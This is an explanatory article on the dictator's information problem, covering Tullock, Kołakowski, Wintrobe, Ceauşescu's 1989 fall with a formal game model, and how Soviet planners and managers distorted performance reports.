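# The dictator's information problem: does repression misinform rulers until their regimes fail?

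## The argument that repression misinforms rulers

The dictator's information problem is a ruler's difficulty in learning the truth from people who fear him. Subjects keep quiet about their complaints, and officials report failures as successes, because they would be punished for telling the truth. A ruler can punish bad news so thoroughly that he stops hearing about problems. This happens in every kind of dictatorship, but it is worst in totalitarian ones because they close most of the other channels through which news could reach the ruler.

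A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that tries to bring all of society, not only its politics, under one command. *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (Friedrich and Brzezinski, 1965) lists six traits: an all-embracing ideology, a single mass party usually led by one man, a system of terror, near-complete control of mass communication, similar control of weapons, and central direction of the economy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars still dispute how widely the word applies, and no state has matched the description in full. *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) points out that even those who worked with the model expected families, churches and some professions to keep some independence. The traits that matter most here are control of mass communication, which removes newspapers that might contradict officials, and central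 direction of the economy, which means that the people who run the farms and factories also write the reports on them.

Many writers have concluded that such states carry a built-in weakness. Their argument consists of three claims:

1. Repression corrupts the ruler's information.
2. The resulting errors compound, because decisions based on false reports produce further failures, which officials then also hide.
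3. The errors end the regime.

Proponents use the argument against the once widely held view that a totalitarian state could last indefinitely. Lipset and Bence recall that Western observers on the Left and the Right both thought it close to impossible that the Soviet Union would break down from within, though they disagreed about nearly everything else in the country.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false. A misinformed ruler may make mistakes that events soon correct. A ruler whose mistakes pile up may stay in power for decades if other people suffer the consequences.

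### Three kinds of information

The word "information" covers three different things in this argument, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Loyalty information is what a ruler knows about who supports him and who would act against him. If a manager sacked the last two people who didn't applaud his speeches, and all his staff now applaud, he can't tell from the applause which of them are looking for other jobs.

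Performance information is what a ruler knows about what his officials have done and with what results. He may have to rely on officials to report on their own work, just as a head office may rely on a branch manager to report that he has had the roof repaired. Economists call this a principal-agent problem: subordinates may not do their work or report on it truthfully when their interests differ from their superior's.

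Dispersed knowledge is knowledge of local needs, costs and possibilities that is spread across many people and often never written down. A bus driver knows which stop floods after heavy rain and how long the passengers outside the hospital need to board. He isn't hiding any of this, but there is no form on which he would report it. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this kind of knowledge.

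A ruler can have one kind of information and lack the other. A secret police force with an informer in every factory may know exactly who tells jokes about the leader but not whether the factory's tractors run. A ministry with honest statisticians may know exactly how many tractors there are and still be surprised when the drivers strike. Dispersed knowledge fits awkwardly into an argument about repression, because central command alone can keep it from the ruler even where nobody is afraid and nobody lies. Repression makes the loss worse by discouraging people from volunteering what they know.

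The remedies differ too. Informers may improve loyalty information and audits may improve performance information, but neither does much for the bus driver's knowledge. A ruler can use that knowledge only by letting the driver, or somebody close to him, decide. Loyalty information can be divided further, because a dictator may watch his generals closely and still misjudge the public. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova 2026) separates what a ruler must know about the elite's intentions from what he must know about the public's grievances.

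### From Xenophon to Wintrobe

The loyalty problem appears as early as Xenophon's *Hiero*, an imaginary conversation from the fourth century BC between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse. Simonides supposes that a tyrant must enjoy what he hears more than other men do, since everyone praises him and nobody abuses him to his face. Hiero answers that the people who stay silent are thinking ill of him and that the praise may be flattery. He says that people who fear a tyrant imitate affection as closely as they can, and that plots come most often from those who make the greatest show of love.

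Later in the dialogue Hiero turns to the people a tyrant can employ. He recognises good men as easily as anyone does, but he fears the brave because they might strike for freedom, the wise because they might scheme, and the just because the crowd might want them as leaders. Once he has done away with them, he has only worse men to rely on. This is an early statement of what political scientists now call the loyalty-competence trade-off, in which a ruler is safer with less able subordinates because able ones may betray him. Hiero knows that the praise is worthless as evidence, but he has nothing better. A ruler in that position is uncertain and frightened, and he may make different mistakes from a ruler who believes false reports.

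Modern writers shifted their attention from the tyrant's state of mind to the machinery of government. The political scientist Karl Deutsch presented "Cracks in the Monolith" at a conference on totalitarianism held by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in March 1953. Friedrich edited the proceedings, *Totalitarianism* (1954). Lipset and Bence report that Deutsch meant cracks the regime could not close because of the social constraints on it. Deutsch also developed a general theory of politics as communication. In *Aplikovatelnost teorie komunikace na zkoumání politických systémů*, a Czech study that adapts the theory, Váňa treats a political system's survival as depending on its ability to create, receive and process information, make decisions, apply them and reflect on the results. On such an account, even without traitors, a state can fail because messages arrive late or garbled,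 or because nobody acts on them.

Gordon Tullock, an American economist who had spent nine years in the Foreign Service, explained in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) why officials would mislead their superiors. Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson, reviewing his work for Econlib, write that he starts from the premise that civil servants want promotion as much as anyone else does. A firm can judge its employees roughly by what they add to its profits, but a government office has no such measure, so superiors rely on seniority, popularity and flattery. Officials therefore learn to tell their superiors what they want to hear. Mises Wire, the outlet of a free-market institute, emphasizes this point when it applies Tullock's book to American presidents and their envoys.

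Tullock drew on his own service in a democracy, so the mechanism can operate without a dictator. Repression strengthens it by raising the penalty for honesty from a missed promotion to prison or death, and by silencing the journalists, courts and opposition parties who could tell the ruler that a report is false.

The exiled Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski (1971), in *In Stalin's Countries*, applied this reasoning to Soviet-type states. In the English version (Partisan Review, 1973), he wrote that "the misinformation of rulers is built into the system". By his account, Stalin responded to unfavourable statistics by murdering the statisticians and learned about life on collective farms from films. Such excesses had since become rarer, but the mechanism remained. Junior officials supply the reports and are held responsible for what is in them, so reporting unfavourable news amounts, as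 Kołakowski put it, to self-denunciation. Rival cliques near the top also use every fact against whoever holds office. He argued that a truthful reporting service would have to be a large, independent organisation, which the rulers cannot tolerate.

Kołakowski (1973) thought self-deception worked partly as a defence, since the lies strengthen the structure of power and most of the harm falls on society. He did not conclude that the lies would bring the rulers down. Without resistance, he expected repression to increase until the system resembled Orwell's. The same essay describes despotic socialism as dying slowly behind an intact front, but there he stresses that nobody defends the system out of conviction any longer. He therefore accepts the first of the three claims but gives a reason to doubt that the third follows from it.

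The name "dictator's dilemma" comes from *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of the economist Ronald Wintrobe's book on the political economy of dictatorship (1998). Wintrobe argues that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. His example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize for the lyre, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly. Unlike Hiero, who distrusts all praise, Nero believed them and concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

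As used here, the dilemma is that the more a ruler represses, the less he can trust signs of support, so he cannot tell when force is needed. Later theorists have modeled it formally, and Timur Kuran has studied how people who hide their discontent from the police also hide it from one another.

### The arithmetic of a hierarchy

Performance information usually has to climb. A foreman reports to a factory director, the director to a local office, and so on up to the minister. Suppose that there are six levels, and that each passes on 90% of what it receives. The share that reaches the top is

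0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

Nearly half the message is lost, although no single official lost more than a tenth of it. If instead nothing is lost but each level raises a production figure by 10%, the figure at the top is 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77 times the true one. Tullock called this effect "whispering down the lane" and held that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Some of the error arises without any bad motive. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* gives the example of a weather expert's metaphor, which a listener further along the chain may take literally.

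Whether the errors are honest matters more than their size. If each of the six officials in the production example instead makes a random error of 10%, equally likely to be upward or downward, some of the errors offset others. The final figure is then typically off by about 25%, and only one report in 64 is the full 77% too high. If the minister adds up reports from a hundred similar factories, each with its own independent chain, the total is typically off by only about 2.5%. Career-driven errors all point the same way, because every official gains from looking successful. If the reports from a hundred factories are each 77% too high, so is their total, and adding more factories doesn't reduce the percentage error.

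The same holds for lost messages. Suppose a hundred items of news, half of them bad, pass in turn through six officials who each drop a tenth of what reaches them. If they drop items at random, about 53 reach the ruler and roughly half of those are bad, so the ruler knows less but has a fair sample. If each official drops the most embarrassing tenth, about 53 items still arrive, but only about three are bad.

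A ruler can correct inflated reports only if he knows how much each level adds, and he rarely does. If each level adds 10%, he can divide by 1.77 to recover the true figure. A report of 177 tonnes then means 100 tonnes, but it means about 132 if each official added 5%, and about 77 if each added 15%. Once officials learn that he discounts their figures, they have a reason to inflate them further. Discounting also makes an honest official, who added nothing, look like a failure.

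He can also shorten the chain. If each level inflates its report by 10%, two levels produce an error of 21% instead of 77%. Or he can inspect without warning, the remedy Tullock favoured. Both have drawbacks, since a ruler who cuts out the middle levels gives up much of the reason for having a bureaucracy, which can gather far more information than one person can. A third option is to pay for the truth. Dixit (2006) models officials who alone know what it costs to provide a public service, and finds that a ruler must give them a share of the gains before they will reveal it. Predatory rulers are less willing to share, so they put up with poorer services. In that model, a ruler can govern badly without being fooled, because he has decided that better information is too expensive.

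### What evidence each claim needs

To show that repression corrupts information, a researcher has to compare what the ruler heard with an independent measure of the truth, and show that fear widened the gap. False figures alone prove little, because the officials Tullock describes distort reports in a democracy. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that nobody told the ruler. Lipset and Bence report that in the 1970s and 1980s the American demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet sources to show that infant mortality in the Soviet Union was rising and adults were dying younger, so someone in the Soviet state had recorded signs of the decline. The leaders may not have seen these figures, believed them or cared about them, and only the first two possibilities concern information. Foreign estimates are a poor check here. Western economists who relied on Soviet data came to estimate Soviet output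 at about 60% of American output, a figure that Lipset and Bence call untenable.

To show that errors compound, a researcher needs evidence over time. For example, a government might base a procurement quota on a false harvest figure, leading officials to file a second false report to hide the shortfall. The researcher must also look for cases where errors were corrected. Shortages, lost battles and foreign prices can expose a false report even if no official tells the truth, and some rulers change course when that happens.

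The claim that errors end regimes is the hardest to establish, because regimes that fall usually have several problems. Lipset and Bence call nationalism the Achilles' heel of Communism. The sociologist Randall Collins, whose 1980 analysis they count among the few good forecasts, expected Soviet decline because the country had overextended itself economically, militarily and politically. A perfectly informed Politburo could have faced the same problems. A fair test would compare fallen regimes with equally misinformed survivors, and also look for rulers who saw the danger clearly but still lost power. Talgatova's review of the recent literature lists the long-term effect of information control on regime stability among the open questions.

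The available records make such a test difficult. A dictatorship's archives usually open only after it has fallen, so the best-documented cases are failures. Suppose twenty dictatorships are equally misinformed and five fall for unrelated reasons. Historians would find false reports in all five archives and might conclude that false reports destroy dictatorships, because the files of the fifteen equally misinformed survivors are closed. Váňa's study uses the fall of the Eastern bloc to test Deutsch's ideas, but every Communist government there lost power, so the bloc by itself offers no survivor for comparison. The bias can also hide successes. If a surviving regime has found a way to get honest reports from frightened officials, the evidence is probably in files that no outsider has read.

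## Romania 1989: a ruler who misjudged his support

Nicolae Ceauşescu led Communist Romania from 1965 until December 1989. That month, a rally his officials had organized to support him collapsed on live television, and four days later he was dead. His fall is a standard illustration of the dictator's dilemma and the opening example in a paper that models the dilemma mathematically. The case fits parts of the model well, but Ceauşescu used force and still fell, which cannot happen in the model.

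### From Timişoara to the firing squad

The unrest began in Timişoara, a city in western Romania, when the police tried to remove László Tőkés, an ethnic Hungarian pastor, from his parish. Romanians and Hungarians resisted together. According to Munteanu's *New Evidence on the 1989 Crisis in Romania* (2001), Ceauşescu blamed foreign spies for stirring up "hooligans" and ordered the police, the army and the Securitate (the secret police) to use all necessary force. They killed more than 70 people in a few days, but the protests continued. On 20 December the army withdrew to its barracks because it was unwilling to cause massive casualties while Ceauşescu was away in Iran.

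Ceauşescu returned that day and demanded a demonstration in Bucharest to show that the capital's workers supported him. He had some reason to expect success, though the evidence was old. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out that 21 years earlier, in August 1968, tens of thousands of Romanians had cheered him in the same square when he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia.

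*The Romanian Revolution of December 1989* (Scurtu 2010) gives a timed account of the next two days. On 21 December officials brought people to the square hours early and placed them according to a plan, with flags and portraits of Ceauşescu and his wife Elena. During his speech the crowd heard a noise like a firecracker, then a wheeze from the loudspeakers. People in the front rows dropped their portraits and ducked. Ceauşescu called "Alo, alo" into the microphone, hurriedly promised higher wages and pensions, and left the balcony without waiting for the usual cheers.

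Gehlbach and colleagues describe jeers and shouts from the crowd, whereas Scurtu describes people panicking because they thought somebody was attacking them. If the crowd was frightened, it may not have been hostile, so the interruption alone is weaker evidence of Ceauşescu's unpopularity than it looks. The hostility was clear by evening, when tens of thousands of people filled the city centre shouting "Down with the assassin!"

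That night soldiers and police killed about 50 people in Bucharest and arrested 1,245. At about 1 a.m. the defence minister, Vasile Milea, and the head of the Securitate, Iulian Vlad, told Ceauşescu that they had cleared the city centre. At dawn workers set out from the big factories, and by 8:30 demonstrators had filled the centre again. At 9:10 Milea ordered the army not to fire, and about 20 minutes later he killed himself.

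Ceauşescu gave Milea's job to General Victor Stănculescu, who had had his leg put in plaster at a hospital during the night to avoid taking part in the repression. Two regiments were on their way to defend the Central Committee building. Stănculescu ordered them back to barracks, then told Ceauşescu that they were coming. Vlad ordered the Securitate troops outside not to fire. The Ceauşescus left by helicopter from the roof at 12:06 p.m., and on 25 December a military court tried them and soldiers shot them. The killing had continued after they fled, in what Ursu and Bădilă (2024) describe as a short counter-revolution that was bloodier than the revolution.

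### What his security police had told him

Ceauşescu knew that he had opponents, even if he was, as Gehlbach and colleagues put it, "apparently oblivious of his unpopularity". In March 1989 six retired party leaders sent him an open letter asking, among other things, for more food to reach the population. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation of the Meeting of the Executive Political Committee* (1989), from the same month, record him telling colleagues about a foreign spy and about former party members he called political hooligans. If Wikipedia's *1989 in Romania* is right, the Securitate stopped an attempted workers' revolt at a Timişoara factory on 23 November, the day before the Central Committee unanimously re-elected him.

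There is little evidence of what the Securitate told Ceauşescu in December. According to a statement reproduced in Hall (2014), an officer telexed a report from Timişoara at about 1 a.m. on 19 December, with Major-General Emil Macri's approval, saying there was no information that instigators or leaders had come from abroad. Ceauşescu was blaming foreigners, so this was unwelcome news, but the officer still sent it. It is not known whether the report reached him. If it did, it did not change his explanation of the unrest. According to *Romania* (1989), an item in the CIA's daily intelligence bulletin, he went on national television on 20 December and again blamed hooligans and foreign intelligence services. On the evening after the failed rally, he told officials that he had not "the slightest doubt" that this was an organized attempt to destabilize the country.

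Ceauşescu may therefore have misjudged his support more because of what he believed than because of what he was told. A ruler who thinks foreign agents are behind all unrest can receive accurate news of every protest and still conclude that his people support him. Scurtu writes that by the evening of 21 December, Ceauşescu had received news that the revolt had spread across much of western Romania. He was most interested in the American invasion of Panama and the debates of the Soviet parliament, because he was convinced that Bush and Gorbachev had agreed to replace him.

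Outsiders saw the discontent with far fewer resources than the Romanian security services had. Kastory (2020), in *Nastroje społeczne w Rumunii u progu rewolucji 1989 roku*, finds that Polish diplomats in Bucharest noticed each manifestation of resistance and followed the beginnings of an organized opposition. The security services were the largest in Eastern Europe relative to population, according to Country Studies' *Romania Almost Free, 1989 1990*, and they probably noticed at least as much. In December 2022, Romania's intelligence service declassified 13 volumes of files on the revolution, including Securitate reports, according to Radio Romania International's *SRI declassifies the Revolution files* (2022). These files may show what the security services told their superiors, though the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The end of the Cold War in Romania, 1989* describes the records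 of Ceauşescu's last days as scarce and only selectively declassified.

A diligent secret police could have listed the people who had already complained or protested, but on 21 December Ceaușescu needed to know how everybody else would behave once they saw others protesting.

### The dilemma as a game

Wintrobe described the dilemma in words. Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo, Anton Shirikov and Dmitriy Vorobyev turned it into a game between a ruler and an opposition, which they set out in a 2024 discussion paper and published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2025. Their game has four steps:

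1. The ruler is either popular, with probability p, or unpopular. Neither he nor the opposition can observe which, but both know p.
2. Both see a public signal, such as the behaviour of a crowd. A popular ruler always sees support. An unpopular ruler sees support with probability q, because frightened people pretend.
3. The ruler decides whether to mobilize, which here means deploying his security forces before any challenge comes. Mobilization guarantees his survival but is costly. If holding power is worth 1 to him, then power minus the cost of mobilizing is worth π (pi), which is less than 1.
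4. The opposition sees what he has done and decides whether to challenge him. A challenge costs it k, and winning power is worth 1.

The ruler falls only if he is unpopular, has not mobilized and faces a challenge. Repression raises q because more people hide their discontent, and this is the source of Wintrobe's dilemma. Repression also raises π because a repressive state has already paid and organized its security forces, so using them costs less.

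If p = 0.3 and k = 0.4, then out of 100 rulers in this position, 30 are popular and 70 are unpopular. Some of the 70 see open discontent. These rulers know at once that they are unpopular, as does the opposition, so the rulers mobilize and survive. The difficult cases are the rulers who see support.

The opposition will challenge such a ruler if the chance that he is unpopular is greater than 0.4, the cost of trying. To stay at home, it must think him at least 60% likely to be popular. The 30 popular rulers make up 60% of a group of 50, so the opposition will hold back as long as no more than 20 unpopular rulers are enjoying the same applause. Twenty out of 70 is 0.286. Once q exceeds 0.286, applause no longer deters a challenge, and the dilemma begins. The general formula for this point is

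q = k/(1 − k) × p/(1 − p).

Now let q be 0.5. Half of the 70 unpopular rulers see support, as do all 30 popular ones, for a total of 65. Only 46% of those who see support are popular. Each of the 65 can mobilize, for a payoff of π, or do nothing, for an expected payoff of 0.46, since he then survives only if he is popular. If π is 0.4, doing nothing has the higher expected payoff, so all 65 do nothing. The opposition challenges, and the 54% who are unpopular lose power.

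At q = 0.9, 63 of the 70 unpopular rulers see support, so a ruler who hears applause has only a 32% chance of being popular and knows less than before. But if π has risen to 0.8, mobilizing is worth 0.8 and gambling is worth 0.32, so he mobilizes whatever the crowd does, and he survives.

The table below adds a mildly repressive regime for comparison.

| | Mild repression | Moderate repression | Severe repression |
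|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| π | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rulers who see support, out of 100 | 44 | 65 | 93 |
| Chance that a ruler who sees support is popular | 68% | 46% | 32% |
| What happens after visible support | No mobilization, no challenge | No mobilization, challenge | Mobilization, no challenge |
| Rulers who fall, out of 100 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The ruler's information gets steadily worse from left to right, but his risk of losing power rises and then falls. This result matters most for the argument that repression destroys regimes. Moderate repression is dangerous for the ruler because it makes applause unreliable without making force easy to use. A very repressive ruler can be poorly informed and still safe as long as force remains easy to use.

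The dangerous range doesn't always exist. When the dilemma begins, a ruler who hears applause still has a 60% chance of being popular. If π is already above 0.6 by then, he goes straight from trusting the applause to mobilizing, and never gambles. So a ruler who organizes an efficient security force before he has frightened the public into silence may avoid the danger.

The model assumes, rather than finds, that repression hides discontent. Its rulers know p and q, discount the applause correctly and take a calculated risk, much as Xenophon's Hiero might have. But the Ceauşescu whom Gehlbach and colleagues describe was more like Wintrobe's Nero, who believed the applause. A ruler who believes it will gamble even where the true odds favour mobilizing, so real dictators may be in danger over a wider range of conditions than the model implies.

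### Elections that a ruler can lose

The opposition's beliefs cause as much of the trouble as the ruler's. At q = 0.5, the opposition challenges all 65 rulers who see support because it can't tell which of them are popular. Gehlbach and colleagues show that a partly rigged election can help.

Suppose each of the 65 rulers who saw support holds an election designed so that popular rulers always win and unpopular ones win 57% of the time. The 30 popular rulers win, and so do 20 of the 35 unpopular ones. Of the 50 winners, 60% are popular, just enough to make a challenge not worthwhile. The opposition leaves all 50 alone and removes the 15 losers. Survival among the 65 rises from 30 (46%) to 50 (77%).

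The election works only because a ruler can lose it. If he rigged it so that all 65 won, the opposition would learn nothing from a victory and would challenge them all. He therefore has to commit in advance to a partly honest election, for example by admitting observers in certain cities or letting some real opponents stand. He also has to accept the result, because in the model a ruler who has lost an election cannot mobilize in time. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile, who both stepped down after losing votes they had allowed.

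Elections can also lead a ruler to take risks he would otherwise avoid. If q is still 0.5 and π is also 0.5, he mobilizes when there is no election, because 0.5 is better than 0.46, and he is certain to survive. With an election, he prefers the 77% chance of surviving without mobilizing, so he loses power 23% of the time. He is still better off on average, because he usually keeps power without having to mobilize. Very repressive rulers gain nothing from an election, because at q = 0.9 it would raise their chance of surviving without mobilizing only to 54%, well below a π of 0.8.

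Elections do not necessarily make a regime less repressive, either. In the discussion paper, a ruler who can manage elections may choose more repression or less, depending on how hard it is to build a repressive state. The abstract of the journal version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), emphasizes that elections can allow more repression.

Slantchev and Matush (2016), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, object to earlier models of this kind because an election reveals discontent only if discontented people vote honestly. People who hide their views from the police have good reason to hide them at the polling station too, unless they trust the secrecy of the ballot. The objection also applies to the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, which lets the ruler choose how closely the election result follows his real popularity but leaves out voters' fear.

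Ceauşescu had no such way to measure his support. Romanian elections offered only candidates from a single official front, so winning them was no evidence of popularity, and he had only rallies to go by.

### When the army stops obeying

In the model, a ruler mobilizes when he sees discontent, and he survives. Ceauşescu saw discontent at midday on 21 December and sent in troops that night, but he had lost power by the following noon. Country Studies calls his secret police ruthlessly efficient, so he looks more like the severe ruler in the table than the moderate one, and the severe ruler should have been safe.

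The model's weaker assumption is that soldiers obey orders. Ceauşescu mobilized early in Timişoara, but the army there gave up before the Bucharest rally took place. A defender of the model could argue, with some justification, that he acted too late in Bucharest. In the model, a ruler mobilizes as a precaution before a challenge, whereas Ceauşescu gathered a huge crowd in the capital when a revolt was already under way.

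A small change to the model allows for troops who might disobey. Suppose everybody thinks the severe ruler (q = 0.9) has troops with a 50% chance of obeying. While the public appears to support him, he has a 68% chance of being unpopular. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and the troops refuse, which has a probability of 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34. That is below the 0.4 needed to make a challenge worthwhile, so the opposition stays at home. Now suppose the crowd turns on him in public. Everybody then knows he is unpopular, so a challenge succeeds with probability 0.5, and the opposition goes ahead even though his army is no less reliable than before.

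If the army might not obey, a very repressive ruler still needs public applause, even if nobody fully believes it is sincere. Ceauşescu broadcast the rally live, and so risked showing the whole country, including his soldiers, that the applause had stopped.

CIA analysts had seen the same weak point. Their bulletin of 21 December said that if the unrest reached the capital, some security officials might refuse to keep using deadly force against their fellow citizens, and that any break in discipline would bring sudden collapse. In Bucharest the use of force made such a break more likely. Scurtu describes the workers' march on 22 December as a spontaneous reaction to the night's killings, and attributes the suicide of Milea, who was in charge of the mobilization, to remorse over them. The model assumes that mobilization only deters people, so it leaves out both effects.

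Ceauşescu did try to find out whether his subordinates were still loyal. At his last meeting with the party leadership, at 9:45 that morning, he asked who was determined to fight, and they all said, in one way or another, that they were. When he asked what they would do now, Vlad answered, "We do as you said." By about 10:15, on Scurtu's account, the army, the Securitate and the police had all abandoned him. Vlad later told a Senate commission that he had proposed arresting Ceauşescu the night before and that Milea could not bring himself to do it. Vlad had good reason to say this after the revolution, and nobody can check it with Milea. But Vlad's order to the troops not to fire supports the view that Ceauşescu could not rely on declarations of loyalty made to his face, whether they came from a general or a crowd.

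Stănculescu's assurance that the regiments were coming was also false. He had already decided not to fight and needed to hide this from Ceauşescu, whereas Tullock's officials lie to cover up their failures. With an automated force that could not refuse an order, a general would not get to make that decision.

Slantchev and Matush argue that the security forces in East Germany and Czechoslovakia dispersed demonstrators when ordered to, and that repression ended because governments stopped giving the orders. They therefore warn against assuming that regimes fall because their troops refuse to fire. In their model, a ruler may drop repression deliberately, betting that his supporters will come out to defend him once they feel threatened. Romania fits this account badly, because Ceauşescu was still trying to use force when his generals withdrew it. He wavered at the last meeting, saying that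 "we cannot fire at the workers", but he then declared a state of emergency and put Stănculescu in command of the army.

Better information might have stopped Ceauşescu from calling the rally, but it is less clear that it would have saved his regime. By 21 December the Communist governments of Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had already lost power or were losing it, and Scurtu lists more than a dozen Romanian towns where people were demonstrating against Ceauşescu. Even if he had known exactly how unpopular he was, he would have needed soldiers willing to shoot, and the army had already shown in Timişoara that there was a limit to how many people it would kill for him.

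## Soviet planning: what planners could not know, and whether computers could have told them

Ceauşescu misjudged people's loyalty. Soviet planners had to know other things, such as how much steel a mill could make and which factories needed it most. They lacked performance information because managers hid or falsified it, and they lacked dispersed knowledge because nobody had written much of it down. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether planners could manage without that knowledge, and advances in computing have revived the argument.

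### Calculation without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument with an essay available in English as *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises 1990). He considered a state that owns all the land, factories, machines and raw materials. Nobody there can buy or sell a machine, so machines have no market price. A planner considering a railway can list the steel, timber and labour it would use and the journeys it would shorten, but has no common unit in which to compare them. A private company compares them in money. If passengers and freight customers won't pay enough to cover the cost of the steel, somebody else probably has a better use for it. Mises concluded that socialism makes rational economic calculation impossible.

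In *Why a Socialist Economy is “Impossible”*, his postscript to Mises's essay, Joseph Salerno insists that Mises meant “impossible” literally and wasn't just predicting inefficiency or a lack of local knowledge. Literal impossibility is hard to reconcile with a planned economy that lasted about sixty years, even if Soviet planners could consult foreign prices.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a socialist state could have prices without private owners. His scheme kept ordinary markets for consumer goods and labour. For machines and materials, a planning board would find prices by trial and error:

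1. The board announces a price for each good.
2. Factory managers treat the price as fixed, choose the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more unit would cost more than it sells for.
3. The board watches the stocks. It raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up, and the managers adjust again.

The planning board doesn't need to know how any factory works, because a shortage shows that a price is too low. Lange was confident enough to promise Mises a statue in the future board's halls, as Hayek (1945) recalls in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*.

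Hayek thought that economists who reasoned in this way had assumed away the hard part, because they started from a full list of resources, techniques and wants that no single person has ever held. Much of the information on it is what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of a machine that stands idle on Thursdays, and another earns his living by filling half-empty cargo ships. This knowledge can't reach a central office through statistics, because a statistician has to group together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter. For example, a board that sets one price for steel sheet can't allow for sheets that are in the wrong warehouse.

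Hayek also argued that economic problems arise only from change. If nothing ever changed, a planner could draw up one good plan and keep to it. In practice suppliers fail to deliver and machines break, and somebody has to find a substitute the same day.

### What happens when tin runs short

Hayek used tin to show how prices deal with change. Suppose that buyers use 100 tonnes of tin a year at a price of $20,000 a tonne. Radio makers take 40 tonnes for solder and would pay up to $50,000 a tonne. Canneries take another 40 and would pay up to $30,000. Toymakers take the last 20, but at $22,000 they would switch to another metal. Then a mine floods and the supply falls to 90 tonnes.

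Sellers can't meet the demand for tin, so they raise the price. At $22,000 some toymakers stop buying, demand falls by 10 tonnes, and the shortage ends. The economy loses 10 tonnes of the least valuable use, or $220,000. The toymakers don't know that a mine has flooded, and nobody else knows that the toymakers have a substitute. Nobody has to ask them, because they reveal it by buying less.

A planner who doesn't know what the tin is worth to each user might cut everyone by 10%. The radio makers lose 4 tonnes, the canneries 4 and the toymakers 2, at a cost of

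4 × $50,000 + 4 × $30,000 + 2 × $22,000 = $364,000.

The planner could do better by asking each industry how badly it needs its tin. But every manager who hopes to keep his allocation has a reason to say he can't do without it, so the planner, who already lacks knowledge that is dispersed across industries, soon gets false reports as well.

Hayek admitted that prices adjust imperfectly, especially when they are rigid. Prices also reflect what people can pay, so a poor family's need for tinned food counts for less than a rich family's wish for a second radio. He argued that prices still work better than central planning because they move thousands of people in roughly the right direction, although hardly any of them know why.

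### How Gosplan made a plan

Soviet planners never adopted Lange's scheme. They set prices by decree, often left them unchanged for years, and directed factories through output targets. The Politburo chose the priorities, and Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, turned them into figures for ministries and regions. The ministries and regions then divided those figures among factories and farms.

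Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, an account for a single good that listed where it would come from (production, stocks and imports) and where it would go. If the planned uses of steel exceeded the supply, planners ordered more steel or cut somebody's allocation. But each correction upset other balances. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for mining equipment, and the Politburo wants 100 more tonnes of steel. The mills need 50 more tonnes of coal to make it, the mines need 5 more tonnes of steel to dig that coal, those 5 tonnes take another 2.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. The totals settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal.

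With two goods this takes a minute. Gosplan kept balances for roughly two thousand product groups and for most of its history worked with paper and adding machines, so planners could follow only a few of these rounds. A plan that stopped at 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal would provide too little of both, and some factory would not get the supplies it needed.

Planners saved themselves work by setting each factory's target a few per cent above its output the year before. Economists call this a ratchet. Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes a year and its target is 100. Each year the planners set the target 3% above the previous year's output, and they never lower it. A director who makes 120 tonnes in the first year earns his bonus, but his next target is 123.6, which he can't reach, and he never earns another. If he makes only what the plan requires, his target reaches 119.4 in the seventh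 year, and he earns seven bonuses before he fails.

*Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) cites research showing that a director who missed his monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50% of his basic salary. Directors also needed slack because their supplies might not arrive and planners might raise the target without warning. They therefore hid equipment, materials and even workers. Investigators found a textile factory near Vladimir that met its plan with undeclared machines, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan that reported high yields by not counting some of its fields. Harrison found few such cases in the files, possibly because hidden reserves usually let directors meet their targets and nobody had cause to look.

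### Padding the results

A manager with no reserves left could lie about his output. Russians called the invented part *pripiski*, or add-ons. Harrison studied summaries of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases that the Communist Party's own investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Where the files allow a comparison, the average fraud was 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. These averages greatly overstate how much Soviet output as a whole was inflated, because the files contain only frauds that somebody noticed and thought serious. Former Soviet officials told Western researchers that small lies were universal and big ones were rare.

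The mildest method was to count output from the next month. In August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk told Moscow that it had met its plan, though it did not finish the August tanks until mid-September. It was then 44% short of its September plan, and the provincial party secretary, who knew this, told the director to catch up in five days. Moscow heard that the September plan was complete too, and awarded the factory third prize in a national competition. The fraud probably came out because the workers, who knew the truth, grumbled about the prize.

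Farm officials went further. In November 1960 the farms of Ukraine's Ovruch district were short of potatoes. Local leaders issued receipts for 2,000 tons that the farms promised to deliver in spring, and the state's purchasing office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton for them. By spring the promised potatoes were gone. As agreed, the farms "bought back" the missing crop at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The records showed that the farms had met their quota and that the purchasing office had bought 2,000 tons and sold them at the normal margin, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the industrial workers of eastern Ukraine had no potatoes.

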